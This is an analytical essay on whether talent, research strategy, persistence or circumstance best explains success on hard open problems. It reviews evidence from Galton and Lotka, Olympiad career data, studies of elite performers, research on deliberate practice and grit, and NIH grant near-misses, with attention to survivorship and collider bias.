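# What predicts success on hard open research problems: talent, strategy, persistence or circumstance

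## What counts as success, and why it is hard to explain

A hard open problem is a question that competent people have tried to answer and nobody has. Every research field has some, from unproved conjectures in mathematics to diseases whose cause is unknown. Occasionally one person solves a problem on which others have failed for years. People usually explain such successes by the solver's ability, the choice of problem and method, sustained effort, or circumstance, which includes chance. The explanation matters to funders, who will look for gifted people if they credit ability but spend the same money on instruments, colleagues and time if they credit circumstance. It also matters in young fields such as AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, where most of the central problems are still open.

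In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton, the English polymath who founded the statistical study of heredity, asked how much of a man's success comes from his opportunities and how much from his natural power of intellect. He already called this "a very old question". He argued that ability, zeal and a capacity for hard labour run in families together, as one "concrete triple event". He believed that if the eminent men of any period had been swapped as babies and raised in other people's homes, a fair share of those who stayed healthy to fifty would still have become eminent.

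Galton's cousin Charles Darwin distinguished intellect from effort. In a letter of December 1869, which Pearson printed in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Darwin wrote that he had always thought men, fools excepted, differed little in intellect, "only in zeal and hard work". *Hereditary Genius* had partly changed his mind, though he still thought the difference in effort was important. Two years later, in a letter quoted in *Galton's Heritage*, he wrote that many men much cleverer than the discoverers never originate anything. He guessed that the art lay in habitually searching for the causes of whatever happens, which is closer to a method than to intelligence or persistence. Galton conceded in *Hereditary Genius* that some men of science had the capacity for a striking discovery but "had not the luck" to make one. Talent, strategy, persistence and circumstance had therefore all been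 proposed as explanations by 1871.

### Four explanations, and how each could be false

Galton defined natural ability as those qualities of intellect and disposition that urge and qualify a man to do the things that lead to reputation. He then said it was almost a contradiction in terms to doubt that such men generally become eminent. He was right, but only because his definition already included the tendency to become eminent. An explanation of success has to be one that the facts could contradict, so talent, strategy, persistence and circumstance must each be defined without looking at who succeeded.

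Talent here means a person's problem-solving ability at a given time, regardless of how much of it is inherited or learned. The talent explanation predicts that when people work on equally hard problems with similar time and support, those with more ability will solve more of them. It would be false if ability scores taken beforehand did not predict who later succeeded.

Research strategy is the choice of which problem to attack, by which approach, in what order, and when to stop. Research taste is the skill of judging, before the results are in, which problems and approaches will be worth the work. Strategy would explain nothing if equally able people who chose differently did equally well. It would also explain nothing if nobody could tell a good choice from a bad one until the problem was solved, because saying that a researcher "picked the right approach" would then only mean that she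 succeeded.

Persistence is continued effort after failure, on one problem or across a career. A fair test compares people who kept going with equally able people in similar positions who stopped. It should also distinguish persistence with a problem from persistence with an approach, because evidence that one helps doesn't show that the other does. A mathematician, for example, can spend ten years on one conjecture and abandon five methods along the way.

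Circumstance is everything outside the researcher's ability and choices, including timing, tools, colleagues, funding and chance. It does not matter if the same people would have had the same results in another decade or laboratory, which is roughly what Galton claimed about changelings. Chance is hard to isolate because researchers mostly infer it from whatever the other explanations leave unpredicted, and that remainder also includes any ability that nobody measured.

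Success can depend on more than one of talent, strategy, persistence and circumstance, and their contributions need not add up to 100 per cent. If a result needed both an unusually able chemist and a new instrument, removing either would have prevented it, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

### Three questions and three yardsticks

People who argue about scientific success are often answering different questions: who has a productive career, who makes a breakthrough, or whether a given problem gets solved. An explanation that is right for one may be wrong for another.

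The factors that explain when a problem is solved can differ from those that explain who solves it. Galton notes in *Hereditary Genius* that photography, the electric telegraph and the prediction of Neptune all had rival claimants. He concludes that discoveries usually come when the time is ripe, with "a small accident" often settling who gets there first. If so, timing largely decides whether a problem is solved in a given decade. Talent may still decide which few people are in a position to solve it, and luck may decide which of them gets the credit.

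Having a productive career is also different from making a breakthrough. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026), a statistical analysis of Google Scholar records, found that the top 10% of a leading scientist's articles receive about 70% of that scientist's citations. Most papers by very successful scientists therefore receive relatively few citations, and the habits that help a scientist publish steadily may not be the ones that produce a breakthrough. Some researchers do connect the two. *The Q-Factor* (2021), for example, models the impact of each paper as a combination of luck and a constant, Q, specific to each scientist.

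Citations are the usual measure of success because they are plentiful and easy to count. They show how much other authors used or at least mentioned a paper, which depends partly on how many people work in the area. They miss influence that never appears in print. Galton gave the example of a Dr Small, who belonged with James Watt to the Lunar Society, a Midlands club. Small apparently shaped the thinking of everyone around him but left little except his name. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued from citation patterns that only a minority of scientists contribute to scientific progress, and The Spectator (1972) reported that they had demolished the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's view that science advances largely through the work of mediocre men. Citation counts can show that most papers attract little notice, but they are much weaker evidence that the people who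 wrote those papers contributed nothing. Citation counts also favour people who chose questions they could finish, because five years of failed attempts on a hard open problem may yield no paper.

Prizes come closer to what most people mean by a breakthrough, since a committee has judged the work and usually waited to see whether it lasts. But each Nobel prize in a science goes to at most three people a year, however many deserve it, and the losers on the shortlist may differ very little from the winners. Fame can also mislead as a measure of success. Galton, whose only measure was reputation, admitted that one striking discovery often prolongs a man's reputation unduly.

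The most direct measure of success is whether the problem was solved. In mathematics, a checked proof settles this, but the measure is harder to apply in fields with no agreed test for when a question is closed. Even in mathematics, it gives all the credit to the person who took the last step. It also provides little data about each person, because most people who solve a famous problem solve only one, and a single success isn't enough to tell whether someone would solve half of such problems or a twentieth.

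### How unequal the output is

By any measure of success, a few people account for a great deal of it. In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers per author in an index of the chemical literature for 1907 to 1916, using only surnames beginning with A or B. According to Coile's summary in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1977), he found that the number of people making *n* contributions is about 1/*n*² of the number making one, a pattern now called Lotka's law. Because the shares must sum to 100%, the law implies that 6/π² of authors, or about 61%, write only one paper. Of 1,000 authors, about 608 would write one paper, 152 two, 68 three and 38 four. About 64 would write ten or more, and about six would write a hundred or more.

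The real chemists came close to this. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, went back to the full data, which covered 6,891 authors and 22,934 papers. They found that 57.9% of the authors had one paper each, and that this group produced about 17% of the papers. The Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had the most, with 346. Lotka credited only the senior author of a joint paper, and he remarked that such totals were not really the product of one person.

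Lotka's law is a good approximation, but it can't hold exactly. It implies an infinite average output, because the few most prolific researchers would contribute without limit. Lotka avoided this problem by leaving out everyone with more than 30 papers when he fitted his curve, which removed about a sixth of the papers. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, fitted the whole set and got a clearly better match from a curve that starts out much like Lotka's but falls faster at high paper counts.

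Recent figures are similar. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) found that the most productive 10% of Polish scientists wrote almost half of the country's papers and the top 1% about a tenth, and that these shares barely changed over 30 years. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) weighted papers by the prestige of the journal and found that the top tenth's share rose above half in several fields. Citations are even more concentrated. In the Google Scholar analysis, the top tenth of a university's scientists received about 65% of its citations and the bottom half about 3%. John Ioannidis and colleagues, as reported in the Nintil blog post *newton hypothesis*, found that only 1% of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011 did so every year, and that this 1% wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

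Several quite different processes can produce this lopsided distribution, so these numbers alone don't show that it reflects talent. Ability itself might be that unequal. Or researchers might differ modestly in many respects, such as finding good questions, finishing drafts and answering referees, and the effects of these differences might multiply. Or early success might bring the grants and students that make later success more likely, which would produce unequal results even among identical people. Smolinsky suspects a mixture of differences in career length and rate of work. Separating these possibilities requires information about the researchers beyond how much they published.

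### What a sample of winners hides

Research on what predicts success most often goes wrong by studying only the people who succeeded. This error, called survivorship bias, leaves out those who did the same things and failed. If every solver of a famous problem worked on it for years, we learn little about persistence until we know how many others worked on it for years and got nowhere.

In *Hereditary Genius*, Galton took his men of science from the most prominent names in ordinary biographical dictionaries, which left out people who had failed to win a reputation. His sample can therefore support his claim that few men won high reputations without great gifts, but not his claim that few men with great gifts failed to win reputations. He needed both claims to conclude that the eminent and the naturally capable are largely the same people.

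Collider bias is a false or distorted association between two causes that appears when someone studies only cases selected for an effect that both causes share. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which the arrows from the two causes collide at their common effect. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of quantum physics, classes survivorship bias as a type of collider bias in which survival is the common effect.

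In an invented group of 10,000 researchers, 10% are talented and 10% are persistent. The two traits are independent, so talented researchers are just as likely as others to be persistent. Either trait is enough to get a researcher into the elite.

| | All researchers | Elite |
|---|---|---|
| Talented and persistent | 100 | 100 |
| Talented only | 900 | 900 |
| Persistent only | 900 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 |
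| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| Persistent, among the talented | 10% | 10% |
| Persistent, among the untalented | 10% | 100% |

The elite has 1,900 members. Of its 1,000 talented members, 10% are persistent. The other 900 are all persistent, because without talent they could only get in through persistence. Talent and persistence are unrelated among the full 10,000, but their correlation within the elite is −0.9. Someone who surveyed only the elite might conclude that gifted people are lazy, or that a psychological law makes hard work compensate for a lack of talent. *The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything*, a forum post, describes a mild form of this that teachers meet, in which cleverness and hard work can look opposed among pupils whom a school has placed in the same ability set.

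The size of the distortion depends on how the traits combine. If entry required both, the elite would have 100 members, all of them talented and persistent, and comparing them could not show that either trait mattered. If instead a researcher with neither trait had a 1% chance of reaching the elite, and each trait multiplied that chance by four, the elite would have about 169 members. Of these, 31% would be persistent, whether or not they were talented, so no false association would appear. But how the traits combine is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

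In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 adult top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. Among young and sub-elite performers, those who did better early tended to do better later. At the highest adult levels the relation was negative, and the very best had often lagged behind their peers when young. Güllich and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that world-class performance develops differently. The researcher Michel Nivard replied that a positive relation in the whole population can become negative within an elite as "the mechanical consequence of selection" (quoted on the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias*, 2025). *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, makes the same general criticism,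 that elite samples have already been selected for the success that researchers want to explain.

Nivard shows that selection alone could produce the reversal, but not that it produced all of it. People who rise slowly may also learn something that prodigies miss. Still, the review's most quoted finding, that early and later stars are nearly 90% different people, is weaker evidence against early promise than it sounds. In its data on athletes, 82% of international-level juniors never reached that level as adults, but 18% did. The share of all young athletes who ever compete internationally must be far smaller, so early success can strongly predict later success even though most early stars don't go on to achieve it.

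The same problem affects studies of graduate students as well as Nobel laureates. Miller and colleagues concluded that scores on the GRE, the American entrance test for graduate school, do not help predict who completes a physics doctorate. Weissman objected in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2020) that their analysis suffered from collider bias and a restricted range of scores. Departments tend to admit low scorers only if they have other strengths. Those strengths help them finish, which makes the test look useless.

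The remedy is to choose the group before anyone knows how its members will turn out, and then follow all of them, including those who leave research. Few studies do this. One that comes close followed contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school pupils, into their adult careers.

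## The case for talent

The International Mathematical Olympiad is unusually useful for testing whether ability predicts success, because it measures how well pupils from many countries solve hard problems before any of them has a research career. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up what all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 had achieved in mathematics by 2015. Only about 22% took a PhD in mathematics, and the results include those who left the subject.

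Each country sends up to six pupils, all under 20 and not yet at university. They face six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. The average contestant in the sample scored 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule use the score as their measure of teenage talent.

### What a contest score predicts

Agarwal and Gaule found that higher scorers did better on every measure, after allowing for country and year. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations and a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD. If those percentages compound, a contestant who scored 11 points more than another would have about a third more publications and nearly 60% more citations. Each point was also associated with a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour that 1% of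 contestants received. The chance of winning the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, was 0.03 percentage points higher per point, and 0.2% of contestants won it.

Points on the harder problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. This makes sense if good preparation is enough for most contestants to solve the easy problems, while the hard ones require abilities closer to those needed in research.

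These averages combine two effects. Talented pupils may be more likely to become mathematicians, and they may also be better mathematicians once they do. A gifted pupil who becomes a banker publishes no mathematics, so differences in career choice alone could produce much of the pattern. Agarwal and Gaule largely avoid this problem by comparing only people with mathematics PhDs. They compared 145 gold medallists and 520 silver and bronze medallists with the roughly 89,000 people who earned such a PhD between 1990 and 2010, about 9,000 of them at the ten top-ranked universities. The medallists, especially the gold medallists, published more and were cited more than even the top-ten graduates. The gap was much wider for Congress invitations and Fields Medals, and a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a top-ten graduate.

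That last figure is based on very few people. If 0.2% of 4,710 contestants won the Fields Medal, that is about nine, and some of them may not have won Olympiad gold. If all nine did, but two had gone into finance instead, the multiple would have been 39 rather than fifty. The prize also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who were already advanced at 18. Still, the multiple could shrink a good deal and remain large. It may also be too low, because the top-ten graduates seem to include some of the gold medallists.

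Olympiad problems are also quite different from open ones. Agarwal and Gaule point out that a contestant knows a solution exists, has very little time to find it, and works without books or colleagues. A researcher has to decide what to ask and may spend years on a question that turns out to have no good answer. The forum post *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* says contests are closer to real mathematics than school lessons are, but calls them "greatly misleading".

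So the score is a rough measure of research ability. Rough measures usually make a link look weaker than it is, here because luck on the day lowers some able pupils' scores and raises those of some less able ones. The true link between ability and later research could therefore be stronger than 2.6% a point. It could also be weaker, because a medal may help a career directly by impressing admissions committees, and because a pupil who scores 40 has probably practised for years, so the score partly measures diligence rather than talent.

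### Equal scores, unequal careers

Contestants with the same score have different careers depending on where they come from, so ability isn't all that matters. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They were also about half as likely to take a PhD at a top-ten university. The gap in papers was about 19% for lower-middle-income countries and 8% for upper-middle-income ones.

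In the same estimates, contestants from low-income countries had fewer papers and citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Each gap was about as large as the one between contestants who scored 12 points apart. On average, a contestant from a low-income country who scored 28 had roughly the research record of one from a rich country who scored 16.

Agarwal and Gaule can't say what causes the gap. Pupils in poorer countries may care less about mathematics itself and more about using the contest to get into a good university. They may also train harder for it, in which case the same score would reflect less ability, although rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials. Weaker universities at home and better pay outside research could also explain the gap. Agarwal and Gaule looked up the medallists' jobs by hand. Medallists from low-income countries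 were no more likely than those from rich countries to work in another academic field, and there was no clear sign that more of them had gone into industry.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from all the poorer countries had published at the rich-country rate, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. That estimate covers only pupils who reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists, so the contest has probably missed many equally able children elsewhere. Galton thought that a fair share of eminent men would have become eminent in almost any home. The Olympiad results support his view that ability is important, but they suggest that he badly underrated the influence of the home, or at least of the country.

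### Differences within the top 1%

Olympiad contestants are such an extreme group that their results may not apply to able people in general. Agarwal and Gaule mention a Finnish study that found only a fairly weak link between scores on the spatial part of an army entrance test and becoming an inventor. Perhaps ability matters up to some level, and above it other things decide who succeeds.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project, identifies children with exceptional test scores at around age 12, many of them in the top 1%, and follows them into adulthood. In 1992 Camilla Benbow, one of its leaders, asked whether differences in mathematical ability within the top 1% still mattered for achievement between the ages of 13 and 23. The 2025 review by Güllich and colleagues, otherwise the main challenge to the talent explanation, lists her paper among the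 studies in which better early performance was associated with better later performance. That fits the Olympiad results, in which higher scores still predicted success among pupils who were all far above average. But Benbow measured academic achievement, and very few people have solved an open problem by 23.

The project's data look much less favourable to talent when later success is measured by income. Güllich and colleagues combined data on 2,329 of its participants with a far larger set of earnings records and concluded that the top 1% of children by cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties are 99% different people.

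That figure needs some unpacking. To calculate an overlap, Güllich and colleagues in effect divide the number of people who belong to both groups by the number who belong to either:

overlap = (people in both groups) / (people in at least one group)

In a single population, the top 5% of earners outnumber the top 1% of children by ability five to one. Even if every one of those children became a top earner, only a fifth of the combined group would belong to both, and the method would give a difference of 80% between the groups. If childhood ability had no connection with income, the figure would be about 99%.

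The reported 99% is therefore close to what chance would produce. This calculation combines two different datasets, so it is rough, but it suggests that test scores at 12 are poor predictors of who will earn the most. They may still be good predictors of who will do good research, since a mathematics professor often earns much less than an equally able fund manager.

### Early stars and later ones

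The review's best-known claim, that early and adult stars are nearly 90% different people, is based on the same formula. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis, in a post excerpted on bubbles.town, called this a base-rate fallacy, meaning that it ignores how many more young people are outside the early elite than in it.

The review's figures for athletes show what he meant. They fit together if, out of 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 compete at international junior level:

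| | Later reached senior international level | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 junior internationals | 180 | 820 |
| 99,000 other young athletes | 440 | 98,560 |

In this example, 1,440 people reach international level as juniors or adults, and only 180 of them do so as both. The two groups are therefore nearly 90% different, and about 71% of the adult internationals were not junior internationals. Yet 18% of the junior internationals reach that level as adults, compared with 0.44% of everyone else, so they are about 40 times as likely to do so. Güllich and colleagues give the figure as 49 times, which is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, and say that it doesn't conflict with their findings.

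At most about nine of the 145 Olympiad gold medallists with PhDs won a Fields Medal, so more than 90% did not, even though a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win one as a PhD graduate of a top-ten programme.

The review's other claim, that the very best adults had often lagged behind their rivals when young, is harder to answer. Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and found that the future laureates' work ranked lower by citations in the early years. In Germany, 45 Nobel laureates had taken longer to become full professors than 307 winners of the country's highest science award. In chess, players who had ranked in the world's top three averaged 48 rating points more at their peak than players ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points fewer at age 14.

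Güllich and colleagues suggest that a slow start can help. Nobel laureates had spent more time on other disciplines than national prizewinners had, and people who try several fields may be more likely to find the one that suits them. Varied experience might also make them better learners, and starting intensive training later might protect them from burnout. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the chess comparison covers only 15 players in one group and nine in the other, so a few unusual careers could account for it, and selection could account for much of the rest.

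*How to rise to the very top?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the possibility of collider bias. Its example is the NBA, where short players seem to do well because they have to be exceptionally good at everything else to get in.

Something similar could happen with Nobel nominees. Suppose scientists get nominated either for early fame or for a great discovery later, and the committee mostly rewards the discovery. Many of the losing nominees would then have been nominated for their early fame, while many laureates would have been fairly obscure before their discovery. Laureates would have weaker early records than losing nominees even if early brilliance improved everyone's chances of winning.

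If researchers chose people on adult performance alone, a positive link between early and adult performance would normally shrink but stay positive. For selection to turn it negative, early performance must also have helped people get into the group being compared, as early fame may help a scientist get nominated. Güllich and colleagues tried to answer the statistical objection in advance by arguing that neither restriction of range nor regression to the mean fits a negative link. Restriction of range is the narrow spread of performance among top performers, which *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article in the Journal of Expertise, treats as a general threat to research on experts. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. Güllich and colleagues are right about both, but their answer doesn't cover groups that people entered partly because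 of their early performance, which is what critics such as Michel Nivard had in mind.

The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tested the problem with simulations and long-term records of chess players and athletes. The distortions depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. Among elite performers, weak positive and weak negative effects could look the same, so the negative link is a poor basis for deciding whom to train.

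Güllich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that early top performance is not a sensible criterion for selecting future stars. They recommend looking for children who are above average but not at the top. The Olympiad results suggest the opposite for mathematics. Among contestants whom Agarwal and Gaule chose without regard to later success, the highest scorers had the best chance of a distinguished career. The review still shows how many future top performers early selection can miss. In the athletics example, a programme that took only the junior internationals would select people with excellent odds, but it would miss about seven in ten of the future senior internationals.

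### Whether mathematics needs geniuses

Terence Tao won an Olympiad gold medal as a boy and later a Fields Medal, and Güllich and colleagues name him as a famous example of an early star who became an adult one. But Tao (2007) answers the question in his title, *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, with an emphatic no. He argues that good and useful work requires hard work, a thorough knowledge of one's field, tools from other fields, and conversation with other mathematicians. It also requires "a reasonable amount of intelligence", patience and maturity. Even the most famous proofs, such as Andrew Wiles's of Fermat's Last Theorem and Grigori Perelman's of the Poincaré conjecture, built on a great deal of earlier work by others.

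Tao says that some mathematicians are, at any given time, faster, more careful or more creative than others, but he argues that mathematics has far more interesting problems than the best people can cover. He borrows the idea of comparative advantage from economics. If one mathematician is twice as fast as another at number theory but only slightly faster at geometry, the two will get more done if the slower one works on geometry.

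Agarwal and Gaule found 665 Olympiad medallists with mathematics PhDs, while about 89,000 people earned the degree in the two decades they examined. Even if the medallists publish several times as much as other mathematicians, the others must still do most of the work. Agarwal and Gaule also say that a researcher can succeed without having been good at contest problems, or even interested in mathematics, as a teenager.

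Tao's argument from comparative advantage is weaker for famous open problems, which weren't his main subject. It works when people can spread out over many questions, but when several strong groups are attacking the same conjecture, a slightly slower group can finish second. The Olympiad results fit this distinction, since medallists were further ahead of other PhDs in Fields Medals and Congress invitations than in ordinary publications. Tao partly answers this objection by noting that even the greatest mathematicians have weaknesses, and someone with different tools will sometimes notice what they overlooked. That is surely true of some problems, but success then depends on choosing one of those problems.

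Tao also warns that too much talent can be harmful. People who find everything easy may never learn to work hard or ask basic questions, and they may lack the patience for difficult problems. This could happen to some prodigies, but it can't be common enough among Olympiad contestants to cancel the advantages of ability, because the highest scorers did best on average.

Tao writes that talent is important, but that how a person develops it is even more important. The Olympiad data can't test this, because they include one measurement from each contestant's teens and nothing about how the contestant worked afterwards. Two contestants who scored 30 look the same at the start, even if one gave up on research after the first failed project and the other spent ten years on one conjecture.

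## The case for persistence

In *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses* (1926), the Stanford psychologist Catharine Cox tried to measure ability and persistence in the same people. She concluded that a person with high ability and extreme persistence will achieve more than someone with the highest ability and somewhat less persistence.

Cox's 301 subjects came from roughly the top half of a list of the 1,000 most eminent people in history, which the psychologist James McKeen Cattell had ranked by the space they filled in biographical dictionaries. She left out aristocrats and anyone born before 1450. Subjects such as Descartes and Newton had never taken an intelligence test, so she and her assistants collected what biographers had recorded about each person's early reading, schooling and childhood work. Three psychologists then independently estimated the lowest IQ that would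 account for those records. Thin records tended to produce low estimates, so Cox also calculated corrected figures. For about 100 of the best-documented people, raters scored their youthful character on 67 traits. These people scored well above ordinary people on traits including "persistence of motive and effort."

One problem with these estimates is that everyone involved knew the subjects had become eminent. A biographer of Newton has good reason to mention that he was a stubborn boy, but nobody recorded the childhoods of equally stubborn boys who achieved little. Cox's sample is also open to collider bias, since people with less ability may have needed more persistence to get onto her list. Simonton and Song (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain*, reanalysed 282 of her subjects and found that even within this group, the more eminent ones tended to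 have higher estimated IQs.

Cox shows that famous people usually had reputations for persistence. But to find out whether persistence helps, researchers need to measure it in people before knowing who will succeed.

### Practice and grit

One of the boldest modern claims for effort came in 1993, when the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that differences in deliberate practice could "largely" account for differences in how well people eventually perform. Deliberate practice, in their sense, is designed to improve particular weaknesses and includes feedback on the results. They compared three groups of violinists, all highly trained but of different standards, and found that the better groups had accumulated more of it.

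The violin study implied a correlation of 0.70 between practice and performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that can be predicted from the other, here about half. Later estimates are mostly lower. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, which reports an attempt to repeat the violin study, cites an average correlation of 0.48 across studies of music, or about 23% of the variation. The repeat found a substantial effect, but considerably smaller than the original study's. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, put the share at about a third in both music and chess after allowing for unreliable measurements.

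The largest test, a 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues, combined 88 studies from many fields. Practice predicted a fifth or more of the variation in games and music but only about 1% in professional work, the category closest to research. Ericsson and Kyle Harwell objected in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that Macnamara's team had defined deliberate practice too loosely, counting almost any structured activity. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met a stricter definition, practice explained more than half of the variation after correction for measurement error, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a later reply to Macnamara. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reviews five meta-analyses and concludes instead that practice is important but usually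 leaves more of the variation unexplained than explained.

Even Ericsson's higher figure would settle little about open problems, because someone working on an unproved conjecture has no equivalent of the violin teacher who knows how the piece should sound. None of these correlations shows whether practice produced the skill or skilled people enjoyed practising more. If practice did produce it, that would help explain how researchers acquire talent, but it would be little help in deciding whether a trained researcher should spend a sixth year on a problem after five years of failure.

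Grit is closer to what Cox had in mind. Angela Duckworth and colleagues defined it in *Grit* (2007) as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and measured it by questionnaire. Their samples included 138 undergraduates at an elite American university, two West Point classes of more than 1,200 cadets each, and competitors in a national spelling contest. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the variation in success.

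Marcus Credé and colleagues combined the later research in 2017. *Does grit protect against the adverse effects of depression on academic achievement?* reports that they found a correlation of 0.18 between grit and academic performance, or about 3% of the variation. They also found that people who score high on grit mostly score high on conscientiousness, an older measure of how orderly, hard-working and reliable someone is. *Beyond standardized measures* reports that once Credé's team allowed for conscientiousness, the overall grit score added essentially nothing to the prediction of academic performance.

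The grit questionnaire measures perseverance of effort and consistency of interests, meaning how rarely a person changes goals. *Measuring Perseverance and Passion in Distance Education Students* cites a meta-analysis in which perseverance of effort correlated at 0.20 with students' grades and consistency of interests at only 0.08. Grades are a very different outcome from success in research, but the gap suggests that working hard and sticking to one goal are separate habits, with weaker evidence for the benefits of the second.

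These correlations may understate the effect of persistence because of restricted range. West Point cadets had to be fairly determined to get in, so they probably differ less in grit than young people in general. But researchers with doctorates have been through a similar filter, so a questionnaire about perseverance probably won't help much to identify which of them will solve a hard problem.

### Underestimating the next ten minutes

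Persistence could be valuable even if persistent people do not do much better than others, because nearly everyone might give up too soon. Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, tested this with tasks that lasted a few minutes. In their first experiment, 24 students spent ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. The students then predicted that they would come up with about 10 more ideas in another ten minutes, but they produced about 15. Outside judges rated the later ideas as slightly more original than the earlier ones (1.88 versus 1.76 on a three-point scale).

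Lucas and Nordgren found the same error in larger online groups:

| Task | Predicted further output | Actual further output |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a cardboard box | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Words from a set of letters | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Advertising slogans | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Finding a word that links three others | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Arithmetic problems, first group | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Arithmetic problems, second group | 5.4 | 5.1 |

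People were much better at predicting their progress in arithmetic. Lucas and Nordgren think this is because creative work feels difficult even when it is going well, and people take the difficulty as a sign that they are running out of ideas. In the word-linking task, people who found the first four minutes harder did underestimate themselves more, but the correlation was fairly weak and not clearly stronger than in arithmetic.

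The Thanksgiving students did slow down, from about 22 ideas in the first ten minutes to 15 in the second, but less than they had predicted. Every task also had plenty of answers left to find, whereas a researcher with a failing method may have none. According to Kellogg Insight (2016), the magazine of the business school where Lucas and Nordgren did the work, nobody yet knows whether the result holds over hours, days or weeks. Experienced people may also be less prone to underestimating persistence. In later experiments, described in beSpacific's *People underestimate the value of persistence for creative performance*, Lucas and Nordgren found that people who do a lot of creative work were less likely to believe that creativity drops off with time.

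### After a narrow rejection

The best evidence from working scientists comes from *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019). It examined junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 was worth about $1.3 million over five years, and the NIH mostly funds proposals that reviewers score better than a cut-off. The study compared 623 applicants who had just missed the cut-off with 561 who had just cleared it. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all 11 characteristics checked, including publications, citations, sex and the standing of their institutions, so the rejection was close to a matter of luck.

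Narrowly missing an NIH grant drove some scientists out of the system. A year later, the share still active in it was 11.2 percentage points lower among the near misses than among the narrow winners, and in year seven it was 11.8 points lower. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss added 12.6% to the chance of disappearing permanently from the system over ten years.

The near misses who stayed did better than the winners who stayed. Wang and colleagues defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the winners', and the gap was similar in the five years after that. Both groups published about the same number of papers, though the near misses received on average $0.29 million less from the NIH in the first five years.

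This may be because the rejection made people better scientists, by teaching them something or making them work harder. Or it may be because the scientists who gave up were mostly those who would have written few hits, which would raise the average of the rest even if nobody had improved.

Wang and colleagues tested the dropout explanation by removing people from the winning group until both groups had lost the same share of members. They removed the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, which raised the remaining winners' hit rate about as far as possible. The near misses still did better. So dropout can't explain the whole gap unless rejection also kept some people in science who would have left if they had won, which seems unlikely.

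Alternatively, winning may have made people complacent or tied them to the projects they had proposed. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the near misses with applicants who had cleared the cut-off comfortably. The comfortable winners had clearly better records beforehand, but the two groups performed about equally well over the following ten years, which suggests that the near misses improved.

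The evidence is less decisive than the headline comparison suggests. That comparison counts papers, and papers by the same scientist tend to be similar, so they provide less independent information than their number implies. Wang and colleagues also ran a regression that used only which side of the cut-off an applicant's score fell on. It showed a 6.1% higher probability of a hit paper and 34% more citations per paper, but both estimates only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for hits per scientist fell just short of that threshold.

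Wang and colleagues also could not find out what the near misses had done differently. They looked at whether the near misses had moved to newer topics, found better collaborators, or changed research direction or institution. The near misses tended somewhat to move into fashionable areas, but none of these changes explained the gap, even in combination. Wang and colleagues suggest that effort or grit may be responsible, but they did not measure either.

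The advantage also looks smaller for the near-miss group as a whole, because the loss of members would cancel most of the survivors' gain. Suppose the group lost 11% more of its members than the winners did, and those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, with a hit rate 21% higher. The whole group would then have produced at most about 8% more hits than the winners (0.89 × 1.21 ≈ 1.08).

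Winning a grant didn't protect people for long either. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who won their first such grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had failed to win another. First-time winners drop out fastest four to five years after the award, about when the money runs out. Many narrow winners probably faced the same setback later than the near misses did.

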